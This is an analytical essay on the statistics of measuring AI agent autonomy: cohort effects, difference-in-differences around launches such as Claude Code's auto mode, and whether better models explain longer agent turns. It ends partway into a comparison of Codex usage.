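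0.8m + 0.2a = 5 and 0.6m + 0.4a = 9,

which gives m = 1% and a = 21%. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more often even within the same kind of session. They may watch more closely, or they may bring harder tasks that need more human input.

### The opposite pattern in chat

Longer-standing users of Claude's chat product are less directive, meaning they hand over less to Claude, and they go back and forth with it more. Anthropic reported this in its March 2026 Economic Index report, after sampling a million Claude.ai conversations from February 5 to 12 and comparing people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job — But Someone Using it Might* (Urwin, 2026) gives the directive share as 29.4% for the longer-standing users and 38.1% for the rest. The result went against Anthropic's earlier hypothesis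 that automated use might be more typical of experienced users.

The report controls for differences between users when it compares the share of conversations that succeed, but it shows no such comparison for the directive share. Longer-standing users' success rate was about 5 percentage points higher. That gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people within the same narrow tasks, and was about 4 points after further controls for model, type of use and country. The 8.7-point gap in the directive share is a raw difference between two groups that do different things.

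New and long-standing users ask for quite different things. The types of request whose users were newest on average included haikus, sports scores and food for a party. Those with the longest-standing users included AI research, startup fundraising and revising manuscripts. A sports score takes one question and one answer, whereas a manuscript usually goes through several drafts.

However, the split between work and other uses can't explain the whole gap. According to Urwin, about 49% of longer-standing users' conversations were for work, compared with roughly 42% of newer users'. That 7-point difference could lower the directive share by at most 7 points, and only if every non-work conversation were directive and no work conversation were. The rest of the gap must come from finer differences between tasks or from differences between the users themselves.

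Longer-term users may also have moved their delegated work to other products. Anthropic found that since August 2025, the share of programming and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% in Claude.ai use and grown by 14% in API traffic, which includes Claude Code. A programmer who moves whole jobs to Claude Code and keeps chat for discussion will look less directive in chat while delegating more overall. To detect this, Anthropic would need to combine each person's use across all its products.

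The chat and Claude Code findings are compatible, because an experienced user can auto-approve every action and still send ten follow-up requests. If newcomers' share of use grows by 10 percentage points and nobody's habits change, the directive share in chat rises by about 0.9 points and the auto-approve rate in Claude Code falls by about 2 points. Seeing this pattern after a surge in sign-ups would suggest that the mix of users has changed.

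An influx of new users can also lower the measured length of the longest turns. The 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, and Anthropic suggests that one reason may be that the user base doubled between January and mid-February. If new users supply half of all turns and none of the very long ones, the overall 99.9th percentile equals the 99.8th percentile among established users, so the published figure falls even though nobody has given the agent less autonomy. Anthropic also suggests that people returning from the holidays replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work.

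### Changes in the work people bring

The mix of tasks can change even when the users stay the same. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on its API for the simplest goals, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. If 10 tool calls in every 100 moved from the simplest goals to highly complex ones, measured human involvement would fall by 2 percentage points even if people supervised each kind of work as much as before.

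The fullest record of changing tasks is Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model sorted each session into one of nine kinds of work. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying programs and monitoring systems, grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%.

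Shifts of this size change an average noticeably only if the kinds of work differ a lot. If 14 of every 100 sessions move from fixing code to other work, the average of around ten actions per prompt rises by one only if the other work involves about seven more actions per prompt than fixing code does. Anthropic gives monthly trends for the kinds of work but a single average for actions per prompt, so readers can't calculate how much of a change in the average comes from the mix of work.

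The average session's value, which Anthropic estimated from freelance job postings, rose by 27%. It also rose within single kinds of work, by about 43% for building, 34% for operating software and 32% for fixing, so the move away from fixing code can't be the main reason. People brought more valuable jobs of the same kind, but they may not have been the same people. The 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 users, an average of 1.7 each over seven months. Most users appear too rarely for their later sessions to be compared with their earlier ones, so the study is better understood as a series of snapshots.

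It also shows how much differences between users can overlap with differences between tasks. An expert's prompt set off about 140% more actions than a novice's. After adjustment, the increase is 9% per level of expertise, which compounds to only about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert. Much of the raw gap is therefore associated with the circumstances in which experts work. The adjustment may remove too much, though, since expertise is probably one reason people attempt more valuable tasks. The study defines expertise as familiarity with the task, not with the tool. A veteran Claude Code user asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner, so a decomposition by tenure alone would miss changes in expertise.

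### Why tenure, date and sign-up time can't all be separated

A company that follows the same people for months still can't tell directly whether they changed because of experience or because of the date. *Cohort Query Processing* (2016), a paper on analysing user activity, groups people into cohorts by when they first performed a chosen action, and defines the age of any later activity as the time since then. For a product this means

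tenure = current date − sign-up date.

Any two of tenure, calendar date and join date determine the third, yet each could have its own effect on autonomy. Users gain experience with tenure (the age effect), a new model or a holiday affects everyone on a given date (the period effect), and people who joined at different times may differ permanently (the cohort effect). The following auto-approve rates are an invented example.

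| Signed up in | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 20% | 22% | 24% |
| November | – | 20% | 22% |
| December | – | – | 20% |

One explanation is that every month of experience adds 2 points, and neither the date nor the sign-up month matters. Another is that experience has no effect, product improvements add 2 points a month for everyone, and each new cohort is 2 points more cautious than the last. Both explanations fit every cell exactly. In the first, users drive the autonomy drift, while in the second, the product is getting better but newcomers' caution hides its effect on them.

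More data of the same kind won't settle it. If a is tenure, t the date and c the sign-up date, and their effects per month are α, β and γ, then for any number k

αa + βt + γc = (α + k)a + (β − k)t + (γ + k)c,

because a − t + c is always zero. An analyst can shift any amount of the trend from one cause to another without changing a single predicted value.

Choosing among these explanations requires an assumption from outside the data. One could assume that people who signed up a few weeks apart are alike, and compare them on the same date. That is doubtful for a product whose user base doubled in about six weeks, or when the starting conditions change, as they did when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced a new default for new sessions on several plans from August 14, 2026. Alternatively, one could assume that the date has no effect on customers who keep using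 a fixed ("pinned") version of the model after newer ones come out. This requires the software around the model to stay the same too, and it ignores what those customers learn from other people.

Measuring experience in sessions, as Anthropic does for Claude Code, separates experience from the calendar, because two people who joined on the same day may have run 50 and 500 sessions by the same date. But comparing them assumes that heavy and light users are otherwise alike, which is false if selection explains the Claude Code curve.

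The ambiguity affects only steady trends. If the auto-approve rate jumps by five points in the same week for every cohort, something must have happened that week to cause it. Gradual experience can't explain the jump, because the users have reached different stages, and a lasting difference between cohorts can't explain it either.

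## Launches, defaults and staged rollouts

When an indicator jumps for every cohort of users in the same week, the most likely cause is a change the company made, such as shipping a feature, changing a default or opening the product to new customers. A changed default affects everyone who never opens the settings, so the indicator rises on the day of the change and then stays roughly level. A new command raises the indicator over weeks, as people find the command and tell each other about it, which can look a lot like growing trust.

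A launch just before an indicator rises is weak evidence that it caused the rise, because AI companies launch things so often that almost any rise will follow a launch. To say how much of the rise the launch caused, an analyst has to estimate how the indicator would have changed without it.

### Extending the old trend

An interrupted time series makes this estimate from a single series. It fits a line to the period before the launch and measures how far the later values depart from that line. If the launch comes at time T,

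y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D,

where y is the indicator at time t, and D is 0 before the launch and 1 after it. The old trend is b, the jump at launch is c, and d is the change in the trend afterwards. A changed default should show up mainly in c, and a feature that spreads by word of mouth mainly in d.

Suppose the auto-approve rate has been climbing by half a percentage point a week and stands at 26% when a feature launches. On the old trend, it would reach 29% six weeks later. If it reaches 35% instead, the launch's estimated effect under this method is 6 points.

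That answer holds only if the old trend would have continued without the launch. If growth was about to level off, the launch may have caused up to 9 points. If a new model came out during the same six weeks, the launch may have caused far fewer than 6. An analyst with only one series cannot tell which case applies.

### Making some users wait

In a holdout, the company withholds the feature from a randomly chosen group of users and gives it to the rest, so it can measure the trend without the feature instead of projecting it. Random selection makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured, and the same new models and holidays affect both. A staged rollout that gives the feature to one group first allows a similar comparison with the users who are still waiting.

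Difference-in-differences subtracts the waiting group's change from the other group's change. Let F be the indicator in the group with the feature and W the indicator in the waiting group, with 0 for before the launch and 1 for after. Then

effect = (F₁ − F₀) − (W₁ − W₀).

Suppose the group with the feature goes from 26% to 35%, and the waiting group from 26% to 29%. The launch accounts for 9 − 3 = 6 points, and an analyst should look for drift in the waiting group's 3-point rise. That rise may come from users growing used to the agent, but also from a better model, a different mix of users or a new classifier, so the company still has to check for the other causes within the waiting group.

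The 6 points may also include some drift, if the extra autonomy was a side effect of the feature. Plotting the gap between the groups week by week, as an event study does, shows how it changes over time. If the gap starts at 4 points and widens to 6 while the feature stays the same, users may be giving the AI more autonomy than the company planned, or they may just be discovering the feature, as the company hoped.

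A holdout big enough to measure a launch can be too small to measure drift. If each of 1,000 waiting users contributes one session per period, and all sessions are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error on the 3-point rise is almost 4 points. With 10,000 users, it is about 1.2 points.

Not everyone who receives a feature uses it. If 60% of the group turn it on and it changes nothing for the others, an average effect of 6 points across the group means an average of 10 points among the people who use it. Comparing only those people with the waiting group would bring back the selection bias that the random draw removed. METR (2026) reports related problems in its experiments on how AI affects developers' productivity. It expects better compliance to reduce its selection problems and suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

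In a rollout with several stages, only people who still lack the feature make a sound comparison group. Suppose the feature's effect on the first group grows by another 2 points in its second month, just as a second group receives the feature and gains 6 points. An analyst who uses the first group as the comparison will subtract those 2 points and report an effect of only 4.

### Spillovers, volunteers and bundled releases

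The launch may also affect the waiting group. Its members may have colleagues with the feature, see how much those colleagues leave to the agent, and loosen their own settings. If this copying accounts for 1 of the waiting group's 3 points, the launch had an effect of 7 points, and only 2 points remain to be examined for drift. Spillovers can also lower the waiting group's figure, for instance if people save their large jobs until they get the feature. Assigning whole organisations to one group or the other reduces both problems but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

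Early access for volunteers causes a different error. People who ask for a new agent feature are probably already delegating more each month. If they would have gone from 26% to 32% without it, the true effect in the example is 3 points, but the formula still gives 6. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning both groups would have changed equally without the launch. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examines 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and warns that this assumption probably fails if adopters differ systematically from other projects, for example by being more active. Checking that both groups followed the same trend before the launch helps, but it can't rule out that people adopted the tool just as they began a bigger project.

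Companies also release several things at once. Johnston and colleagues' chart of active Codex users marks three dates. On the earliest, a macOS app launched and Free and Go accounts got access. The others mark a Windows app and an update for knowledge work. The macOS app could change how existing users work, while free access changes who the users are, and we can't tell from the growth that follows which mattered more. The chart also counts everyone active in the past 28 days, so a person who tries Codex once stays in the count for four weeks, and the effects of releases less than four weeks apart overlap.

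Johnston and colleagues use this chart to show that growth was faster among non-developers. They label people by their requests in the 30 days before June 11, 2026, and use the same labels for earlier months. Someone who left in March made no requests in that period. If the chart leaves such people out, its early counts are too low and it overstates growth.

OpenAI could still estimate the macOS app's own effect by comparing Mac and Windows users who already used Codex on a paid plan before the launch, up to the day the Windows app appeared. The free access gave neither group anything new. If the app leads people to delegate more, the indicators should rise first for Mac users, then for Windows users after their own launch. A second rise at that point would be hard to explain by lasting differences between the groups.

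A developer can also deliberately increase usage without releasing anything, and the cause would not appear in a product changelog. In OpenAI functions such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output tokens rose gradually to about 20% by early April 2026, then to about 75% within a month. Johnston and colleagues connect the period with OpenAI's internal effort to spread Codex among its staff, which included training sessions.

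### The directive share in 2025

Anthropic had no waiting group when it tried to explain why the directive share on Claude.ai rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Automated use is the sum of directive conversations and feedback loops, in which the user hands over a task and gives Claude feedback as needed. The last row of the table, the feedback loop share, is therefore the automated share minus the directive share.

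| Share of Claude.ai conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| All automated use | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Feedback loops | 14% | 10% | 13% |

In September 2025, Anthropic offered two main explanations for the rise. Better models might get more right on the first attempt, so users need fewer follow-ups, or users might have become more confident in handing over whole tasks. It also said the user base might have changed. Anthropic tested none of these explanations but did check two others.

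The classifier changed between the two months, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelling the March conversations and Claude Sonnet 4 labelling those from August. When Anthropic ran the August data through Sonnet 3.7, automated use came out at 45% instead of 49%, and Anthropic concluded that directive use had still risen significantly. However, a third-party summary puts automated use in March at 42%, so the rise is only about 3 points with the same classifier in both months, compared with 7 in the published figures.

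Anthropic also checked whether a change in the mix of tasks explained the increase. Directive use had risen across a wide range of occupational categories, so a shift between broad kinds of work was not the main cause. This check does not rule out changes within occupations, or new users who delegate more in every occupation.

The share then fell, and in January 2026 Anthropic suggested that file creation, persistent memory and Skills (which let users customise workflows) may have moved people back toward collaboration. This is plausible for file creation, since a user who receives a finished document has something to revise. Most of the increase in collaborative use came from people iterating on tasks with Claude, which fits this explanation. But Anthropic presented no comparison between people who used these features and people who didn't. It showed only that the fall, like the earlier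 rise, was spread across occupations.

It had also changed the classifier again, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. It said such effects tend to be modest, but did not report a second run with the old model. The previous classifier change had moved automated use by 4 points, the same amount that automated use fell from August to November. The directive share fell by 7 points, but a rise of about 3 points in feedback loops partly offset this.

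API traffic is a crude comparison group, because the change of classifier affected it too. Automated use of the API fell roughly 2 points, from 77% in August to about three quarters in November. Subtracting this from the 4-point fall on Claude.ai leaves about 2 points specific to the chat product. API customers do very different work, and a new classifier may treat their records differently, so this only hints that the chat features had a small effect.

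Three features and a new classifier arrived between August and November, so no comparison of those two months can separate their effects. A weekly series would show whether the share dropped after each release. If any of the features reached some plans before others, Anthropic could also run a difference-in-differences analysis on its existing records.

The September report contains better evidence of what launches do, because some features affect specific tasks. After Anthropic released web search in March 2025 and a Research mode in April, tasks involving searching electronic sources grew from 0.03% to 0.49% of use, and internet-based research grew from 0.003% to 0.27%. The features support exactly this kind of work. But together these tasks added less than one percentage point of use, so they could account for only a small part of a 12-point rise in the directive share.

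### A new default at Cursor

When a default changes for all customers at once, users don't choose when to switch, which avoids the problem of volunteers. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied such a change at Cursor, which made its agent the default mode. According to *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), a summary on Cursor's own site, the study covered tens of thousands of users. It compared organisations that were already using Cursor before the agent's release with organisations that did not use Cursor during the period. After the default changed, the Cursor group's rate of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into a project) rose by 39% relative to the trend in the other group.

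The average size of a merged change did not move significantly, and neither did the share that developers later reversed. Companies therefore appear to have merged more changes of about the same size. The estimate covers the whole eligible group, not only those who chose to use the agent, so self-selection by keen users can't inflate it.

The comparison group is weaker because it consists of organisations outside Cursor's customer base, which may have been following a different trend anyway. The 39% also includes the effect of anything else Cursor improved during the same period. Delaying the new default for a random set of Cursor's customers would have removed both doubts.

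Merged changes also measure output, and output can grow without the agent acting more independently. Johnston and colleagues cite a May 2026 revision of Sarkar's paper as finding that agents shift software work from typing code toward delegation, which is closer to autonomy. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the outcome measured. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), used a matched event study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that successive generations of AI tools, up to autonomous agents, had together raised coding activity by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%.

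### The same request in two products

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, by Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, compares the same person's use of an older product and a newer one, rather than following users through a launch. Both products are from Perplexity. Search answers questions, and Computer, released on February 25, 2026, is an agent. The researchers, at least one of whom works at Perplexity, looked for users who had opened a session in each product with nearly the same words. They turned each opening request into a vector and kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means identical. Their sample contains 10,000 pairs from 8,357 users.

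*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. The medians were 9 minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search. The comparison held the user and the opening request fixed, so the product alone seems able to raise average running time more than fortyfold. If 1% of a company's Search sessions moved to Computer, the average across both products would rise from 33 to about 48 seconds, even if people asked for the same things.

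Other indicators barely differed or pointed the opposite way. Users stopped 3.7% of Computer sessions and 3.4% of Search sessions. Computer paused for the user's input in 38% of sessions, most often for approval, and Search in 0.8%. Computer pauses more often because it takes actions that need permission, so this measure makes it look less independent than Search.

The study probably overstates what a typical user would see after switching products. It included only Computer sessions that used at least one execution tool, such as running code or creating a file, which excluded sessions where Computer only answered. Identical wording also doesn't explain why someone made a request twice. Some users may have been testing the new agent, and others may have tried it because Search hadn't given them what they needed.

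Matching also misses the new requests that an agent launch brings in, which people would not have given the older product. In a separate sample, 23% of Computer requests involved at least one specific work task that never appeared among the same users' Search requests. The matched pairs therefore show only part of the launch's effect, which is that the agent handles old requests more independently.

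The researchers also used difference-in-differences to test whether adopting Computer changes how much people use Search. They matched adopters with non-adopters on subscription tier, main search topic and earlier search activity, and estimated that adoption added 1.05 Search requests a day. This suggests that a new agent can affect the usage data of an older product. But someone who adopts Computer because they have started a large project would search more anyway, and matching on past activity can't remove the project's effect from the estimate.

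### Auto mode and the meaning of auto-approval

A launch can change what an indicator means as well as its level. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code's old default of manual approval caused approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid approval prompts with a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools, or with a bypass setting that removed every check.

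Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an option between constant prompts and no checks. Before each action runs, a classifier checks whether it is destructive, such as mass deletion of files, so the user no longer has to approve each step. Anthropic said this would allow longer tasks with fewer interruptions, so the developer chose at least part of any rise in autonomy that followed. Intelligibberish's *Claude Code Auto Mode* dates the launch to March 24, 2026. Team customers got it first, and Enterprise and API users were due to get it within days, a gap too short to show how habits change.

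Many people had already stopped approving every step before auto mode became the default in August. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. An auto-approve rate that counts only full auto-approval leaves out much of this behavior.

The new default makes the auto-approval rate ambiguous. Suppose that before the change 25% of sessions run in bypass mode and the rest ask for approval, and that afterwards 10% run in bypass mode, 60% run in auto mode and 30% ask for approval. The rate falls from 25% to 10% if the company counts only bypass sessions, but rises from 25% to 70% if it counts every session in which the agent acts without asking the user. Before August, the rate was some evidence of users' trust, because they had to turn off approval deliberately.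 After the change, a session can run without approval because the user never looked at the setting.

The launch's effect also depends on how users worked before. Auto mode gives the agent more freedom if the user used to approve each step, but less if the user used to bypass all checks, because a classifier can now block its actions. Auto mode also sets aside users' own permission rules if they are broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as a rule that permits any Python command. A single average could hide these opposite effects, so Anthropic should estimate them separately for each group. Enterprise and API customers, whom the August announcement's title does not mention, might serve as a comparison if their trends matched those of other customers before the launch.

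Interruptions also need a new definition. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer's team reports that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026 contained an auto mode denial. A count of human interruptions would miss these denials, and could fall just because the classifier stops some actions before a person needs to.

Users' behaviour helped bring about the launch, which also makes the launch's effect harder to measure. Anthropic built auto mode partly because people were tired of approving actions and many were skipping the prompts. If that habit was still spreading, some of the people the default switched to auto mode in August would soon have stopped approving actions anyway. A comparison of July with September would count their change as an effect of the launch. Estimating how many people this applies to would require a group that kept the old default.

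Anthropic could keep the series comparable by publishing separate counts of actions that a person approved, actions that a standing permission rule allowed, actions that only the classifier checked, and actions that went unchecked. Those categories would keep their meaning when a default changes, but they wouldn't show whether the person read the prompt before approving it. A fall in human approvals after August could therefore overstate the loss of real oversight.

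## Better models and what they explain

A new model is also a launch, but its effect on autonomy is harder to estimate than a new default's because much of it depends on how people use the model. A better model can raise an indicator directly by getting past an error that would have made its predecessor stop and report back. It can also raise the indicator indirectly if people notice what it can do and give it bigger jobs. The direct effect begins when a user switches models, but the indirect effect may take weeks to appear. The direct effect on turn duration can be negative, since a more capable model may finish the same job sooner.

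### The longest turns in Claude Code

Turn-length data from Anthropic's February 2026 study prompted much of this debate. The 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code grew from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. Over the same months, the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was roughly level.

If a better model had lengthened every turn in the same proportion, the median would have risen from 45 seconds to about 81. It came nowhere near that, so whatever caused the rise affected mainly the longest 1% of turns. A small group of people could have caused the rise. Suppose heavy users supply 5% of all turns, and 2% of their turns run longer than 45 minutes. Those long turns make up 0.1% of the total, which puts the 99.9th percentile at 45 minutes even if nobody else has a turn that long.

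Anthropic attributes the flat median to the arrival of new users, who are less likely to give Claude full latitude. Established users' ordinary turns may have grown longer while newcomers held the overall median down. The median may also be flat because most requests are small, since a model that can work for an hour doesn't need longer to answer a question about one function. Comparing medians for users of different tenure would help distinguish these explanations.

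After mid-January, as the user base doubled, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Claude is unlikely to have become less capable in January, so something else probably shortened them within a few weeks, and the same factor may have helped lengthen them earlier. For example, if people ran hobby projects over the holidays, the early January peak was partly seasonal. The study also reports a figure of about 42 minutes, presumably from a later week. Using that figure, the rise since September is around 70% instead of over 80%.

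### Smooth growth across releases

Anthropic argues that if capability alone determined autonomy, "we would expect sharp jumps with each new launch." The growth was smooth, so the company infers that it had several causes, including power users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

The argument assumes that a model has its full effect as soon as it comes out. Suppose instead that each release eventually adds 10 points to some indicator, and that half of the remaining effect arrives every h weeks. After t weeks, a release has contributed

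10 × (1 − 2^(−t/h)).

If a new model comes out every six weeks and this has gone on for a while, the indicator's rise in the k-th week after a release is

10 × (1 − 2^(−1/h)) × 2^(−(k−1)/h) / (1 − 2^(−6/h)).

| Adoption half-life (h) | Rise in the first week after a release | Rise in the sixth week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 2 weeks | 3.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 4 weeks | 2.5 points | 1.0 points |
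| 8 weeks | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |

With a half-life of eight weeks, the weekly rise varies only between about 2.0 and 1.3 points. On a chart with ordinary noise, this would look like a steady climb, even though new models cause all of it. Anthropic's chart also shows a seven-day rolling average, which spreads even an overnight jump over a week. But with a half-life of one or two weeks, the steps should be easy to see.

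People seem to switch models quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily token use from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. After each of three releases, use of the new model jumped and then stabilised within a few weeks. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as developers took up its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These are simple before-and-after comparisons, so a large app joining OpenRouter in the same week as a release could distort them. OpenRouter's users also lean towards programming and character chat. Still, an eight-week half-life looks too slow to be explained by model switching alone.

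Developers take longer to change what they ask for. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* provides the best evidence. It is Melas-Kyriazi's summary, on Cursor's site, of research with Suproteem Sarkar, who also studied the editor's agent default. The research covered developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, when Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were released. Developers first used the better models for more work of similar complexity, and began to bring more complex tasks only after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, high-complexity messages grew by 68% and low-complexity ones by 22%, so the ratio of high to low rose by about 38%.

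Melas-Kyriazi attributes the delay to developers needing time to discover what a model can do and firms needing time to rearrange their work. This interpretation is reasonable, but the summary describes no comparison group without the new models. Cursor also sells access to those models, so it benefits from the conclusion that better AI increases demand for AI.

A delay smooths a curve only if people take different lengths of time, with some trying a harder task on the first day and others two months later. If every developer waited exactly five weeks, the curve would still jump, but five weeks later. In Cursor's data, most of the growth in complex messages came in the last six weeks of the study, so the indirect effect there was fairly concentrated.

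Timing makes the Claude Code series particularly hard to interpret. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. With a delay of four to six weeks, its indirect effect would have started between late December and early January, when the longest turns peaked and many people were on holiday. The growth before late November can't have come from Opus 4.5, though earlier models may have contributed.

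The smooth curve is evidence against a large direct effect. If a release had lengthened the longest turns by ten minutes as soon as people switched, and they switched as fast as OpenRouter's customers did, the chart should show a step. Better models could still have caused most of the growth by changing what people attempted. Two opposite effects could also have hidden each other. For example, a faster model might cut a 45-minute turn to about 40 minutes at first, before bigger tasks stretched it to 53 over the following weeks.

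Anthropic concludes that the rise "isn't purely a result of increased capabilities", and gradual adoption only partly undermines that conclusion. Suppose a new model can do a job in its first week, but users don't give it that job until the eighth. The change required both a new model, because the old one would have failed, and a change in users' habits, because otherwise nobody would have tried. No single percentage then describes how much of the rise is due to the model. An analyst has to specify a comparison, such as the same users over the same eight weeks with the old model.

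The newsletter Latent Space interprets the same chart as showing a release effect, with a dip when the user base doubled and a rebound when Opus 4.6 was released. That model came out in early February and Anthropic published its study on February 18, so the rebound covers two weeks at most. Users who had joined in January were also gaining experience during those weeks.

A sharp jump doesn't prove a capability effect either. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, reports that the share of Cursor's developers who let agents create commits (saved sets of code changes) without a manual step went from 10% to around 40% in a month. He connects the jump with the releases of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. But developers can stop checking commits whether or not a new model comes out, and the two releases were so close together that it's unclear which one mattered. The first thing to check is when the share began to climb,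 because a release can't explain growth that started before it.

### Telemetry from outside Anthropic

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* offers a partial check on Anthropic's figures. Jellyfish, which analyses software teams' data for other companies, combined Claude Code telemetry with GitHub records and found the same general pattern of many short turns and a few very long ones. The median turn lasted 1 minute, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes.

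Jellyfish's 94 minutes are not evidence that turns doubled again after January. Its sample consists of companies that use its service, and its turn lengths include idle gaps. It counts a turn as ending just before the person's next input, so the measured length may include time after the agent has finished. Its formula also adds one minute to every turn, so the lowest possible value is 1 minute. The median is therefore compatible with Anthropic's 45 seconds, but it can't be used to detect a modest change in short turns.

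Jellyfish Research separates the 99.9th percentile by model, which Anthropic's published chart does not. At that percentile, turns on Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes for two months. Those on Opus 4.7 started lower, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. Jellyfish concludes that new models increase the time agents can run. Its data show a temporary increase more clearly than a lasting one, since 90 minutes is well within the range for Opus 4.6. The people who try a model first may have the longest jobs, or they may give it unusually long jobs to test it.

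If few turns run on the new model in its first weeks, a spike like this could be almost invisible in a series that pools all models. Anthropic's smooth curve may therefore hide jumps within single models. The company could easily check this with data from its later study of Claude Code, which covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. At roughly four turns per session, about 1,600 turns would be above the 99.9th percentile, or about 230 a month. That should be enough for a rough monthly series for each widely used model.

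The Opus 4.6 data also allow a weak test of whether users' growing trust lengthens turns. If trust were the main cause, turns should keep getting longer while the model stays the same. Jellyfish describes the series as stable, which counts against trust as the main cause. However, growth at the rate Anthropic reported for the autumn would multiply turn length by about 1.4 in two months, enough to raise it from 70 to 100 minutes, and the published range is too wide to rule that out. Some of the heaviest users also moved to Opus 4.7, which would have shortened the turns left on Opus 4.6.

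Long running times sometimes have little to do with capability or trust. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another that repeated a scheduled check every ten minutes without producing anything. Jellyfish also reports low supervision in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of those below the 90th percentile in length. Part of that gap comes from measuring supervision as the share of a turn's time in which a person is active. One minute of activity is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one.

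### Whether models can handle more than people give them

Anthropic also concludes that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If this is true, autonomy can keep rising for months without any new model, as users catch up with what the existing ones can do.

Part of the evidence is that METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, is much longer than the turns in Claude Code, though Anthropic itself says the two figures are not directly comparable.

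There is also the matter of reliability, since METR's estimate is for tasks that the model fails half the time. For illustration, assume that the chance of failure is the same for every additional minute of human work in a task. A model with a 50% success rate at five hours then has a 95% success rate at

5 hours × ln(0.95)/ln(0.5) ≈ 22 minutes.

A user who wants 19 out of 20 jobs to succeed would be sensible to hand over much less than five hours of work, and this wouldn't mean that the model's capability was going unused. Programmers can often tolerate more failures, because tests catch many mistakes and they can discard a bad attempt. How much autonomy a model "can handle" therefore depends on how serious a failure would be.

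Anthropic's internal data bear more directly on the question. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded. The models improved during those months, so the figures don't show that August's model could have managed with December's level of supervision. People also have less reason to intervene when a session goes well, so the higher success rate may have caused the drop in interventions.

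Some of the stops that keep turns short have nothing to do with capability. Anthropic classified why Claude Code stops on its own. In 35% of cases it offers the user a choice between approaches, in 12% it lacks credentials or access, and in 11% it asks for approval. A better model would still need the user to provide missing credentials. It could pick an approach, but the user might have wanted a different one. How often a model asks also depends on its training, which can change separately from its ability to do the work.

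An experiment could measure the gap directly. On low-risk tasks, the company could randomly select some of the points where Claude would normally ask a question and have it continue with its best guess instead. If users accepted the results about as often as when Claude asked, and reversed no more of them, the questions were unnecessary and the model could have handled more autonomy. The test should use a model that has been available for a while, because a gap on the day of release might exist only because nobody has had time to adapt.

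### One model on two products

The 0.37-point gap in autonomy between Claude Code and chat or Cowork suggests that the product probably matters as well as the model. Anthropic found higher autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 output types. The gap was 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets.

Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When the comparison was restricted to Sonnet, 0.26 points of the gap remained. The other 0.11 points are not a reliable measure of the effect of better models, because the restriction may change the tasks and users as well as the model. People who choose Sonnet in Claude Code may have easier tasks than those who choose Opus.

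Even a perfect estimate of the difference between products would not explain a rise over time. Suppose a new model raises autonomy from 2.00 to 2.50 in chat and from 2.37 to 2.87 in Claude Code. The choice of product accounts for the whole 0.37-point gap both before and after the release, but the new model caused the entire 0.50-point rise in each product.

The gap between products affects a trend only if use shifts from one to the other. If Claude Code's share of all conversations rose from 20% to 40%, the pooled average would rise by 0.2 × 0.37, or about 0.07 points. Such a shift can't affect the turn-duration series, which includes only Claude Code.

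Changes to Claude Code over the autumn could have lengthened its turns, and Anthropic says that the product's efficiency improves daily. To separate this effect from the model's contribution, the company could run the same tasks on the September and January versions of Claude Code, pairing each version with the models from both dates. If the January version lengthens turns with both models, the product contributed. If it lengthens them only with the January model, the increase depends on the product and the model together, and any division of it between them would again be arbitrary.

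### The same agent in different hands

OpenAI's staff and outside users of Codex differ in more ways than running turns in parallel. Johnston and colleagues take these differences as evidence that capability alone doesn't determine use. The figures below are for June 2026.

| | Individual accounts | Organisational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
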